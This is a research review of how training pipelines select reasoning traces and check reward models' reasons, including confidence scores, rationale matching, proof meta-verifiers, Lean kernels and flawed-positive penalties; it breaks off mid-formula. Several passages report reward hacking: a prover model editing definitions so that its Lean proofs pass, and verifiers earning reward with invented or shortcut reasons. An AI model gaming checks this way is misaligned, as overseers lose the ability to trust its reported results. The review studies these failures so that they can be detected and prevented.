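Chen and colleagues argue that R* favours traces that reach the right verdict with little exploration, and that this helps keep hallucination-prone examples out of the training data. But R* measures confidence, not truth, so a false statement gets a high score if the model is confident in it.

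A single mistake barely lowers the mean token probability of a long trace, even if the model assigns the wrong token a very low probability. Suppose a trace has 100 tokens, 99 with a probability of 0.90 and one with a probability of 0.01, such as the wrong digit in "4 × 15 = 50". The mean is 0.891, compared with 0.900 if that token were as likely as the others. The probability of the whole trace, which is the product of all the token probabilities, would fall by a factor of 90. But that product also shrinks with every extra token, so it strongly favours short traces.

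Chen and colleagues' evidence is a worked example and the accuracy of the trained models' verdicts. They didn't count hallucinations in the traces that R* selected or rejected. In the accountancy example, the finished reward model identified the contradiction and chose A. The original QwQ-32B also identified it but, after reversing its judgment several times, chose B for being more thorough. This is only one example, and the two models differ by the whole pipeline, not just by R*.

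A better test compares R* with random selection. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on QwQ-Zero's traces, chosen either by R* or at random from those with the right verdict. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning.

| Model | Before training | Random traces | R* traces | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 71.30 | 81.85 | 82.11 | 0.26 |
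| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.78 | 84.12 | 84.92 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82.28 | 88.81 | 89.62 | 0.81 |

Most of the improvement came from training on any of QwQ-Zero's traces that reached the right verdict, and R* added less than a point. Chen and colleagues call the advantage significant but report no repeated runs or error bars. If R* had no effect, all three differences would still be positive by chance about one time in eight. The gains on reasoning comparisons were somewhat larger, at 0.5 to 1.7 points, while the safety score fell slightly for two of the three models.

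The results for the full pipeline are similarly close. QwQ-32B scored 90.43 before training and 91.98 after the first round of reinforcement learning. The original model fine-tuned on the R* traces scored 92.11, only 0.13 more than the model that generated them. The last round raised the overall score to 92.30 but lowered the score on difficult chat comparisons from 86.18 to 83.55, although it was meant to improve performance on hard cases.

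The final model averaged 83.3 over three benchmarks, against 81.5 for the best earlier generative reward model in the comparison. This is a good result for the pipeline and its base model together, but not evidence that R* removes invented reasons.

### Confidence as a sign of sound reasoning

*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) finds some evidence that changes in token confidence over a trace carry information about whether its answer is right, and that this information can improve the choice of a final answer from 128 traces.

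*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) scores a trace by its least confident stretch, because averaging over the whole trace can hide a breakdown at one step. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) averages only the least likely tenth of the tokens, because many likely tokens are generic and carry little information about quality. In the 100-token example, this filtered score would fall from 0.90 to 0.81, about ten times the drop in the plain mean. A false statement to which the model assigns high probability would still pass.

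*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) found that scoring a trace by its least confident stretch mostly measures the trace's length. Mallappa had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model write 16 solutions to each of 500 problems, then calculated how often a right solution scored higher than a wrong one to the same problem. By chance, this would happen half the time.

| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
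|---|---|---|
| Shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Least confident stretch | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Least confident stretch, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Correct solutions tend to be shorter, and a long trace has more chances to include an unconfident stretch. Once Mallappa removed the effect of length, neither the score nor mean confidence did better than chance. The experiment used one small model, but it shows that any confidence score needs to be compared against length.

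Mallappa also found that confidence drops sharply at words such as "Wait", where a model reconsiders its work, and recovers over about 50 tokens. This supports the claim that R* favours traces with little exploration. On MATH-500, wrong solutions contained slightly more of these words than right ones (6.7 versus 5.8 per thousand tokens). But a model also writes "Wait" when it catches a mistake, so a rule that penalizes hesitation can remove careful traces as well as confused ones.

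All these tests measure whether confidence predicts a right answer. But the pipeline removes wrong verdicts before it uses R*, so R* can work as a filter on reasoning only if confidence separates sound traces from unsound ones when both reach the right verdict.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, came closer to testing this and found that confidence can be a warning sign. They stopped traces at eleven evenly spaced points from start to end and had the model answer immediately. They measured how committed the model already was by the share of these answers that matched its final answer. Another model, o3-mini, then checked the traces for flaws such as misreadings and unsupported conclusions.

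On CommonsenseQA, traces in which the model committed to an answer early averaged 0.47 flaws, compared with 0.17 for traces in which its confidence grew gradually. Among traces with correct answers, 12.5% of the early-commitment traces had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others. The gap was much smaller on some harder benchmarks, such as GPQA, where the averages were 2.78 and 2.50. The flaw counts depend on o3-mini's judgement, although using DeepSeek-R1 instead gave a similar pattern on CommonsenseQA.

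This is a problem for the second factor in R*, which measures confidence in the verdict only after the trace has ended. A reward model that selects A immediately and then generates a justification can be just as confident at the end as one that reached A by comparing the responses. Measuring confidence at several points could help distinguish them. Gai and colleagues used this idea in reinforcement learning, rewarding gradual growth in confidence. On hard Countdown problems, accuracy was 42 percentage points higher and flawed reasoning 48 points lower than with ordinary training.

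Evidence from chemistry also suggests that uncertainty is a poor guide to how often a model hallucinates. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) compared five reasoning models and found that their hallucination rates differed several-fold, while their semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty based on repeated samples, was nearly the same. Even the most faithful of the previously released models made up about one claim in seven. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, and a pattern across models may not hold among traces from one model.

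### When likely traces make good training data

A trace can be useful for training without being sound, so confidence might still help to select data. *The Signal is in the Steps* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025) tested this on mathematics solutions that all had correct answers. It scored each solution by its average log-probability under the student, the model to be fine-tuned, whereas R* uses the probabilities of the model that wrote the trace.

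When all the solutions came from one teacher model, training on the most likely third worked better than training on the least likely third. With QwQ-32B as the teacher, the student averaged 38.2% after training on the most likely third and 32.0% after training on the least likely. This result is the best support for a rule like R*, which also compares traces from a single model, though the result concerns accuracy, not whether the steps are valid.

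Choosing the solution with the highest average probability did worse than choosing at random when Just and colleagues mixed long solutions from three teachers. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 63.2% after training on the most probable solution to each problem, and 65.1% after training on random ones. Average probability seems to be higher for solutions in a familiar style as well as for useful reasoning, and style varies more between teachers than within one. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) finds that such methods are also biased toward solutions with longer steps.

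Just and colleagues got better results by scoring each step with only the problem and a few preceding steps as context, then averaging over steps; the same student reached 72.6%. They argue that students learn individual steps that they can recombine, so it matters more whether a step follows from its immediate context than whether the whole solution reads smoothly. However, the local score is still a probability, so a common mistake can score highly if it is a likely next step.

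### Choosing traces by comparing them

Developers can have a model read the traces and compare their reasoning instead of relying on token probabilities. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024) introduced an early version of this approach, called REPS. REPS selects solutions to train a verifier, a reward model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct.

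A model can reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, 59% of the solutions by Llama-2 7B had the right answer, but GPT-4 judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of those.

REPS runs a knockout tournament among eight solutions that reach the right answer. Llama-2 compares the two solutions in each match five times, alternating their order, and the one it picks more often advances. After seven matches and 35 comparisons, the winner becomes a positive example for training the verifier.

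Kawabata and Sugawara tested the verifier on sets of five solutions, only one of which had both the right answer and valid reasoning. Random choice would pick that one 20% of the time. They also measured ordinary accuracy, which is how often the verifier's top-scoring solution had the right answer.

| Benchmark | Valid solution picked, answer check only | Valid solution picked, REPS | Answer accuracy, answer check only | Answer accuracy, REPS |
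|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 38.90% | 53.05% | 52.40% | 54.75% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 36.02% | 40.90% | 45.80% | 46.90% |
| StrategyQA | 30.13% | 38.96% | 67.10% | 67.25% |

Better training examples clearly improved the verifier's ability to recognize valid reasoning but barely changed its answer accuracy. RewardBench measures only the accuracy of verdicts, so a similar improvement from R* might not show up in its scores. Testing how well the reward model recognizes valid reasoning would show whether R* selects sounder traces, but Chen and colleagues didn't do this.

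REPS can favor longer solutions. When Kawabata and Sugawara used more candidates or more comparisons per match, the winning solutions got longer and the verifier got worse at finding valid reasoning. Llama-2 apparently had a slight preference for longer text, which repeated comparisons amplified. The method also needs a model that can recognize good reasoning. GPT-4 did the final validity check, and it agreed with human annotators fairly well but not perfectly (a kappa of 0.62).

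### Right answers that the model rarely gives

The methods described so far choose the best examples for a model to imitate. *Beyond Correctness* (He, Ren and colleagues, 2025) instead uses some correct answers as negative examples. Its reward model, C2RM, is meant to penalize lucky guesses in science, mathematics and logic.

One method measured confidence by self-consistency. It sampled several answers to the same question and counted an answer as certain if at least half of the samples agreed with it. Solutions that were both correct and certain became positive examples, and all others, including correct but uncertain ones, became negative examples.

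In the ticket problem, two of the four attempts gave 40, so that answer just meets the rule's threshold. Attempt 2 becomes a positive example along with the sound attempt 1, even though it contains two errors that cancel out. If only attempt 1 had given 40, it would have become a negative example despite its correct steps. The rule removes rare right answers, many of which may be guesses, but it also penalizes sound solutions to problems that the model usually gets wrong.

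He and colleagues compared C2RM with reward models trained on correctness alone or confidence alone. They used each model to pick the best of five answers, tested it on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons, and used it as the reward in reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training labels | Best of five | JudgeBench | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
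| Correctness | 47.43 | 63.14 | 48.60 |
| Confidence | 48.35 | 60.29 | 47.81 |
| Both (C2RM) | 47.55 | 64.28 | 53.10 |

Confidence alone did best at choosing among five answers, possibly because the reward model had learned to recognize uncertain wording in text from the same three models. C2RM had a clear advantage only in reinforcement learning, where it also beat a plain outcome reward, at 49.94%. Much of this advantage came from FOLIO, a set of logic problems, where the model trained with C2RM scored 73.4% and the correctness-only version scored 61.1%. On MATH-500, the model trained with C2RM did worse, at 47.8% against 51.0%.

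He and colleagues credit the improvement partly to penalizing poorly reasoned right answers. They didn't check the steps, however, and they suggest the improvement could also have come from the extra labels making the rewards more varied and therefore more useful for training. The policy model trained with C2RM also wrote longer responses, averaging 245 tokens compared with 171 for the correctness-only version, which may have helped on logic problems.

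### Scoring a long trace against the final response

Long-reasoning models make selection harder because they typically write an exploratory trace, with false starts and corrections, and then a tidy solution. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, found that process reward models trained on tidy solutions often misjudge the exploratory part. They trained a new one to score both, using four signals:

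- how similar in meaning each step of the trace is to the corresponding step of the final response
- GPT-4o's judgement of whether the step is correct and makes progress
- how well the step fits with the one before it, compared with steps from unrelated traces
- how often a model solves the problem when it follows a summary of the trace's strategy

They then used several process reward models to select 1,000 traces from a pool of 59,000 and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each selection.

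| Selection method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.7% | 20.0% | 68.4% | 34.8% |
| Math-Shepherd | 13.3% | 6.7% | 67.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter model | 33.3% | 26.7% | 77.0% | 39.4% |
| Human experts | 33.3% | 33.3% | 78.8% | 41.4% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM | 40.0% | 33.3% | 84.8% | 47.5% |

The two AIME sets had only 30 and 15 problems, so ReasonFlux-PRM's lead over human selection on the 2024 set is two problems. The improvement on MATH-500 is more convincing, at 6 points over human selection and 16.4 over random choice. R* gained much less over random choice, but it chose among traces for the same comparison, while ReasonFlux-PRM chose the highest-scoring traces from the whole pool. Some of ReasonFlux-PRM's advantage may come from selecting better problems rather than sounder reasoning.

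Zou and colleagues say that comparing a trace with the final response penalizes hallucinated or off-topic content. The comparison should catch off-topic content more reliably than hallucinations, because a false statement can be very similar in meaning to a true one. For example, "four tickets cost 50 euros" is very close to "four tickets cost 60 euros", and the match is even closer if the final response repeats the trace's mistake. The method relies mainly on GPT-4o to detect false steps, and the experiments don't separate GPT-4o's contribution from that of the other signals.

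## How can a right verdict given for wrong reasons be caught?

A generative reward model trained only on its verdicts can earn full reward with invented reasons. ReasonGRM is trained this way in both of its rounds of reinforcement learning. Catching such judgements requires checking the reasons. Researchers have compared a model's reasons with those of human annotators and trained a second model to check whether the reasons are true. In mathematics, they can also ask the model for a formal proof, which a program can verify.

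### Equal accuracy, different reasons

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Zongqi Wang, Rui Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons in which human experts explained their preferences. When a model's verdict matched the experts', its critique was still flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a seven-billion-parameter reward model. Some of these critiques were false, while others were true but focused on trivia and missed the main fault.

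Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, use the term "spurious correctness" for a right verdict given for wrong reasons. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic response to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic response has a bulleted list.

Researchers measured the share of right verdicts whose reasons didn't match a reference explanation. Two reward models with almost equal accuracy differed greatly on this measure.

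| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious, RRM-32B | Spurious, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Lai and colleagues then used each reward model to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The two reward models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that bad reasons caused the collapse, but their accuracy did not predict it.

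The exact rates are less certain, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. It also had the lowest rates of any model tested, at 1.6% to 5.6%, perhaps partly because its reasons were compared with explanations it had written itself. For two of the benchmarks, it wrote the explanations after seeing the right verdict, much as STaR's model wrote traces from hints.

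### Matching a model's reasons to human ones

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Binghai Wang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team used human explanations as the reference. They took 250 comparisons from each of HelpSteer3's four domains and had GPT-5 split every explanation into separate points, leaving out vague or repeated remarks. They kept comparisons with three to seven points.

In MetaJudge, the model under test lists its five main reasons before giving its verdict. Another language model then scores how well each reason matches each point made by humans, from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match. A reason has to identify the same specific fault, so a general claim that one response is better scores 0.

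Each reason can match only one human point, which stops a model from scoring several times with one broad statement. MetaJudge chooses the pairing π with the highest total score:

S = max over π of Σ sᵢⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the score for human point *i* and model reason *j*, and the sum covers the pairs in π. Rationale consistency is the average, over *N* comparisons, of this total divided by the number of human points *h*:

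RC = (1/N) Σₖ Sₖ / hₖ

In the example about advertisements for Tips, the human expert made four points. Like o3-mini, the stronger o3 agreed with the expert that response B was better.

| Human point | Matched by o3-mini | Matched by o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the product's name | No | Yes |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit the advertisements | No | No |
| A exceeds the limit of 100 characters | No | Yes |
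| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | No | Yes |

The scores are 0 out of 4 for o3-mini and 3 out of 4 for o3. The last point is a criticism of the response the expert preferred, so a model can also earn credit for noticing the winner's weaknesses.

The highest rationale consistency among 19 models was only about 0.4. Over the whole benchmark, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Scores were nearly identical whether a Qwen model or DeepSeek-R1 did the matching.

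Wang and colleagues call right verdicts given for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Their experiments don't test for this. A model that relies on the heading "Under 100 Characters" instead of counting characters is taking a shortcut, which doesn't require intent to deceive.

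### Rewarding the verdict and the reasons together

Binghai Wang and colleagues also used human reasons in training. They multiplied a score for the reasons by the usual outcome reward:

R = R_rationale × R_outcome

The model is rewarded only when its verdict is right and at least one of its reasons matches. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

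The first factor is average precision, which takes the order of the reasons into account:

R_rationale = (1/h) Σₖ P@k × I(k)

I(k) is 1 if reason *k* matches a human point and 0 otherwise. P@k is the share of the first *k* reasons that match. If o3 lists its three matching reasons first, it scores (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If two unmatched reasons come before them, it scores (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4, or about 0.36.

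The researchers trained two models with GRPO, using either this reward or the outcome reward alone. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect subtle differences without being misled by style.

| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
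| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Rewarding the reasons therefore improved the verdicts too, especially on JudgeBench. On the HelpSteer3 comparisons, the combined reward raised rationale consistency from 25% to 37%, whereas rewarding verdicts alone lowered it to 21%. The combined reward mostly prevented a decline outside the training data. On 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators, consistency started at 24% and ended at 25% with the combined reward and 17% when only verdicts were rewarded.

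Verdict-only training also increased the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other, from 18% to 62%. The combined reward reduced that share to almost zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model stopped checking carefully because easier cues earned nearly the same reward.

Training on verdicts doesn't always make reasons worse. In *R-Align*, it raised spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 46.9% for Qwen3-14B, but left it about the same for Qwen3-8B. Ye, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, 2024) found that reasons became more accurate as verdicts did. They trained on pairs of judgements, one with the right verdict and one without, instead of using reinforcement learning, so their model may have had less opportunity to discover shortcuts.

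The better reasons also seem to help the policy model. Wang and colleagues trained one policy with each version of the 30-billion-parameter reward model and tested both on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests. On creative writing, the policy trained with the combined-reward version scored 69.1% and the other scored 62.0%. On the remaining prompts they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

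### Reasons that the annotators didn't list

Rationale consistency measures how many of the human annotator's reasons a model recovers, so it gives no credit for a valid reason the annotator left out. For example, two of the advertisements in response B tell readers to get the product, and none in response A do. This is a fair reason to prefer B, but the expert's four points don't include it.

A model that gives five reasons can match at most five of seven human points, or 71%. A second human expert might also choose different points, so a realistic maximum is probably well below 100%. A score of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the model's reasons are wrong.

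The measure also does little to discourage false reasons. If o3 added an invented reason after its three matching ones, its rationale consistency and its reward would both stay at 0.75. A false reason lowers the reward only when a matching one follows it. The researchers didn't limit the list's length during training, so adding a guess at the end could raise the reward but never reduce it.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues found that rewarding only the share of human points recovered tends to cause reward hacking. They instead used the F1 score, which also depends on the share of the model's reasons that match. With three matching reasons and no others, o3 would score 0.86 on the advertisements. Adding two invented reasons would lower this to 0.67, but so would adding two valid reasons that the expert hadn't listed.

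A model could judge the reasons without a list of human arguments, but it would probably make more mistakes. Zongqi Wang and colleagues tested this on a small sample of 49 critiques that they had labelled as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 73% correctly on its own and 92% when it compared the critiques' main arguments with human ones. GPT-5 mini improved from 49% to 86%.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, tried to make the task easier by dividing it into three questions:

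- **Soundness:** does the cited evidence support each claim, and does each conclusion follow from earlier claims?
- **Coverage:** do the reasons address the important differences between the responses? A language model lists up to six of these without seeing the judgement.
- **Decision support:** do the verified claims favour the chosen response?

The total is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a very low score on one question pulls it down even if the others are high. Within soundness, a conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it depends on, so an invented premise limits the score of every conclusion that relies on it.

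For training, the researchers sampled eight judgements of each comparison. When all eight reached the right verdict, they paired the highest-scoring judgement with the lowest-scoring one and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. Adding these pairs raised the share of RM-Bench comparisons that Llama-3.1-8B judged correctly in both response orders from 46.7% to 52.9%.

Sun and colleagues also edited one response in each of about 1,000 pairs to change a relevant fact, and checked whether the model's reasons changed accordingly. The share that changed accordingly rose from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. This is good evidence that the reasons depended more on what the responses said. It doesn't show that the reasons determined the verdict, and the researchers don't claim that it does. Their soundness and coverage scores also rely on language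 models, which can make mistakes.

### Checking whether reported flaws exist

Mathematical proofs pose a similar problem. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to read a proof, describe any flaws and give a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored the training proofs on the same scale. If the verifier's score is s′ and the expert's is *s*, the verifier earns

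R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Suppose a proof divides by a number that could be zero, and the expert scores it 0. A verifier that also scores it 0 earns the full reward, even if it overlooks the division and wrongly flags a missing case.

To prevent this, DeepSeek's researchers added a meta-verifier, a second model that checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. They trained it on verifier analyses that experts had rated, then included its rating in the verifier's reward:

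R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the verifier follows the required format and 0 otherwise. In the example, the only reported flaw doesn't exist, so R_meta should be 0 and the verifier should earn nothing.

On held-out proofs, the average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. However, the meta-verifier produced these ratings, and training had rewarded the verifier for getting high ones. The increase shows that the training worked as intended, but some of it could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier tends to rate highly. Ratings from independent experts would be stronger evidence.

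The meta-verifier is also designed to ignore errors that the verifier misses. Its instructions are to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. Missed errors lower the verifier's reward only through R_score, so a verifier that finds only one of a proof's two fatal flaws can still earn the full reward.

Rationale consistency has nearly the opposite weakness. It penalizes missing reasons but mostly doesn't penalize invented ones. A reward model that has to explain a preference fully would need both kinds of check.

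Shao and colleagues also used the meta-verifier to label new proofs. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports a flaw several times. An analysis counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm it. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If none of the reported flaws hold up, it gets a 1. In unclear cases, the researchers discard the proof or ask an expert. This process entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

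The same idea applies to the model that writes the proofs. It assesses its own work, and 24% of its maximum reward depends on the accuracy of that assessment. If it writes a worthless proof but identifies the real flaw, it can still earn that 24%, whereas it earns nothing if it rates the proof as complete. Expert graders judged that the final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

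### Later tests of the second check

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reject bad proofs for the wrong reasons. Mathematicians annotated 888 proofs written by models, marking and explaining the errors. Other models then judged the proofs, and gpt-oss-120b compared their explanations with the experts'. The last column counts a rejection only if the model's explanation agreed with the experts'.

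| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a matching explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

By this standard, about a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections had a wrong or incomplete explanation. For Claude Opus 4.8 the share was about 8%, but it rejected far fewer invalid proofs.

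On its own, gpt-oss-120b rejected only 38.7% of the invalid proofs. As a meta-verifier given the experts' notes, it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. A weak verifier can apparently be a reliable meta-verifier if experts have already found the errors, but the DeepSeek meta-verifier doesn't get such notes.

Kong and colleagues also used expert notes to train a verifier. It rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs when rewarded only for its verdicts, and 72.1% when also rewarded for its explanations. It accepted about the same share of valid proofs either way. The test had only 94 proofs, so the gain amounts to a few proofs at most.

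In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) included a second check when training NVIDIA's Nemotron models. About one in eight of their 415,000 fine-tuning examples was a trace in which a model assessed how reliable a proof evaluation was. In a separate reinforcement learning run, they largely followed the DeepSeek reward but dropped the part that rewarded accurate self-assessment.

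In an audit of both models as verifiers on 300 proofs, the fine-tuned model accepted 4.5% of the incorrect proofs, compared with 31.6% for the original. But it also rejected 69.1% of the correct ones, up from 22.8%. The fine-tuning data also included proofs, revisions and ordinary verification, so the audit can't show how much the second check contributed.

Moshkov and colleagues' system won a gold medal at the 2026 IMO with 30 points out of 42. Its verifiers gave too much credit to its solutions to Problems 3 and 6, which earned one point each from the official graders. A separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 made the same mistake. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that model-based verifiers miss some of the same errors, so adding more of them may not help.

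### How far formal proofs avoid the problem

No model has to judge whether the steps of a formal proof follow. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules, so persuasive wording has no effect. A filter can keep the proofs that the kernel accepts and discard the rest.

Lean can check only claims that someone can state formally. It can't check whether a message is sympathetic or an advertisement is persuasive, so it can't replace human reasons in most preference judgements. It also checks only the formal proof, not an ordinary trace written alongside it. Translating the trace into Lean can introduce errors, as *LeanPRM* found with individual steps.

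The kernel also doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. In the ticket problem, it would accept a proof that 100 − 3 × 15 = 55, which is true but leaves out one of the four friends. *SWE-Proof* (2026) describes a similar problem in software repair. In two of three worked examples, the formal model allowed only two values for a behaviour that has three. The correct and incorrect repairs then looked identical in the model, so no proof could distinguish them.

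A model can also exploit the checking program. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) rewarded a model for Lean proofs that compiled and left the target theorem unchanged. But the model could still edit the surrounding definitions, and it learned to cheat. The team closed the loophole, resumed training from an earlier checkpoint and tested both versions on 1,024 problems.

| Version | Passed the basic check | Also passed the stricter check |
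|---|---|---|
| Trained with the loophole | 97.9% | 27.9% |
| Trained after the fix | 69.8% | 48.7% |

The fix lowered the apparent success rate but raised the real one. For this reason, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) recommends using the strictest available checks in any reward. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open mathematical problems, uses a checker called Comparator. Given a trusted version of the statement, Comparator accepts a proof only if the proof establishes exactly that statement, uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and passes when the kernel rechecks it from scratch. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which it runs.

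Published proofs need the same care. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, notes that the three papers OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code. It also warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before readers rely on it, and that in many cases nobody has run those tests systematically.

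The kernel itself can have bugs, and AI agents have become good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes several additional kernels that can recheck a proof. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, which rules out programming mistakes in its checking procedure. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, which assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. We still have to trust something, but it is much smaller than a language model, and independently written kernels are unlikely to share a bug.

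*Riemann con leche* (2026), by con-leche's creator, Joachim Breitner, describes how mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. Loopholes like the one in LongCat-Flash-Prover's reward are the more immediate danger for training, because a model has already learned to use one.

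## How are whole solutions and agent trajectories filtered during training?

Most solutions that a policy model writes during training are ordinary text, which proof checkers can't verify. When a solution reaches the right answer through bad steps, developers can lower its reward, leave it out of the update, or grade the whole solution instead of just the answer. Each approach relies on an imperfect judge during training, and the policy model can learn to exploit it.

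### Flawed right answers before and during training

Ding and colleagues counted flawed positives at both stages. They estimated the rate before training at 20 to 40% by having Qwen3-32B check three models' correct answers to DAPO problems for unreliable reasoning. The models had 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Flawed positives were common on problems a model rarely solved and much less common on those it usually solved.

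When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome reward alone, its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of its right answers still came from flawed solutions. One likely reason is that the reward reinforces flawed and sound solutions equally. The model may also have begun to reach right answers on harder problems, where flaws are more common, which would have hidden some progress on easier ones.

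In a first trial, the researchers gave flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at the start but ended with a higher score on the 2024 AIME. They concluded that flawed positives help while the model can rarely write a sound solution, but hold it back once it can do so more often.

### A detector that has to find the bad step

Having Qwen3-32B read every attempt would slow training too much, so Ding and colleagues trained a smaller generative reward model, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Llama and Qwen models wrote the solutions for its training data. Qwen3-32B marked the first error in each solution with a right answer, repeating this three times, and the researchers kept the solution only if the position was the same each time. This removes unstable labels, but not mistakes that Qwen3-32B makes consistently.

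A detector that only has to say "sound" or "flawed" can often guess. Its reward therefore has two parts:

R = R_outcome + R_process

R_outcome is 1 if the detector classifies the solution correctly and −1 if it doesn't. R_process is zero unless the solution is flawed and the detector says so. In that case it is

R_process = −|t̂ − t| / n

where t̂ is the step the detector named, *t* is the labelled step and *n* is the number of steps. Suppose that a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 3. The detector earns 1 for naming step 3, 0.6 for naming step 7, and −1 for calling the solution sound. A lucky guess still earns something, but less than finding the error. The distance also makes the reward tolerant of labels that are off by a step.

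### A penalty that depends on the other attempts

Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization (FAPO) gives the policy model a reward of 1 for a sound solution with the right answer, 1 − λ for a flawed positive (a right answer reached through unsound reasoning), and −1 for a wrong answer. By default, λ = 1, so flawed positives get a reward of 0. GRPO then compares each reward with the mean of its group, so training encourages a flawed positive when that mean is below 0 and discourages it when the mean is above 0.

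The table shows three groups of eight attempts, with two flawed positives in each group. The last column gives the advantage every correct answer in the group would get without the penalty.

| Stage | Sound, flawed, wrong | Mean reward | Advantage, sound | Advantage, flawed | Advantage, wrong | Any right answer, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1, 2, 5 | −0.5 | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 | +1.29 |
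| Middle | 3, 2, 3 | 0 | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 | +0.77 |
| Late | 5, 2, 1 | +0.5 | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 | +0.38 |

In the early group, most attempts fail and the mean is −0.5, so a flawed positive is better than average and training makes it more likely. In the late group, most attempts are sound and the mean is +0.5, so training makes the flawed positive less likely. If ρ is the number of sound attempts divided by the number of wrong ones, the advantage of a flawed positive becomes negative when

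ρ > 2/λ − 1

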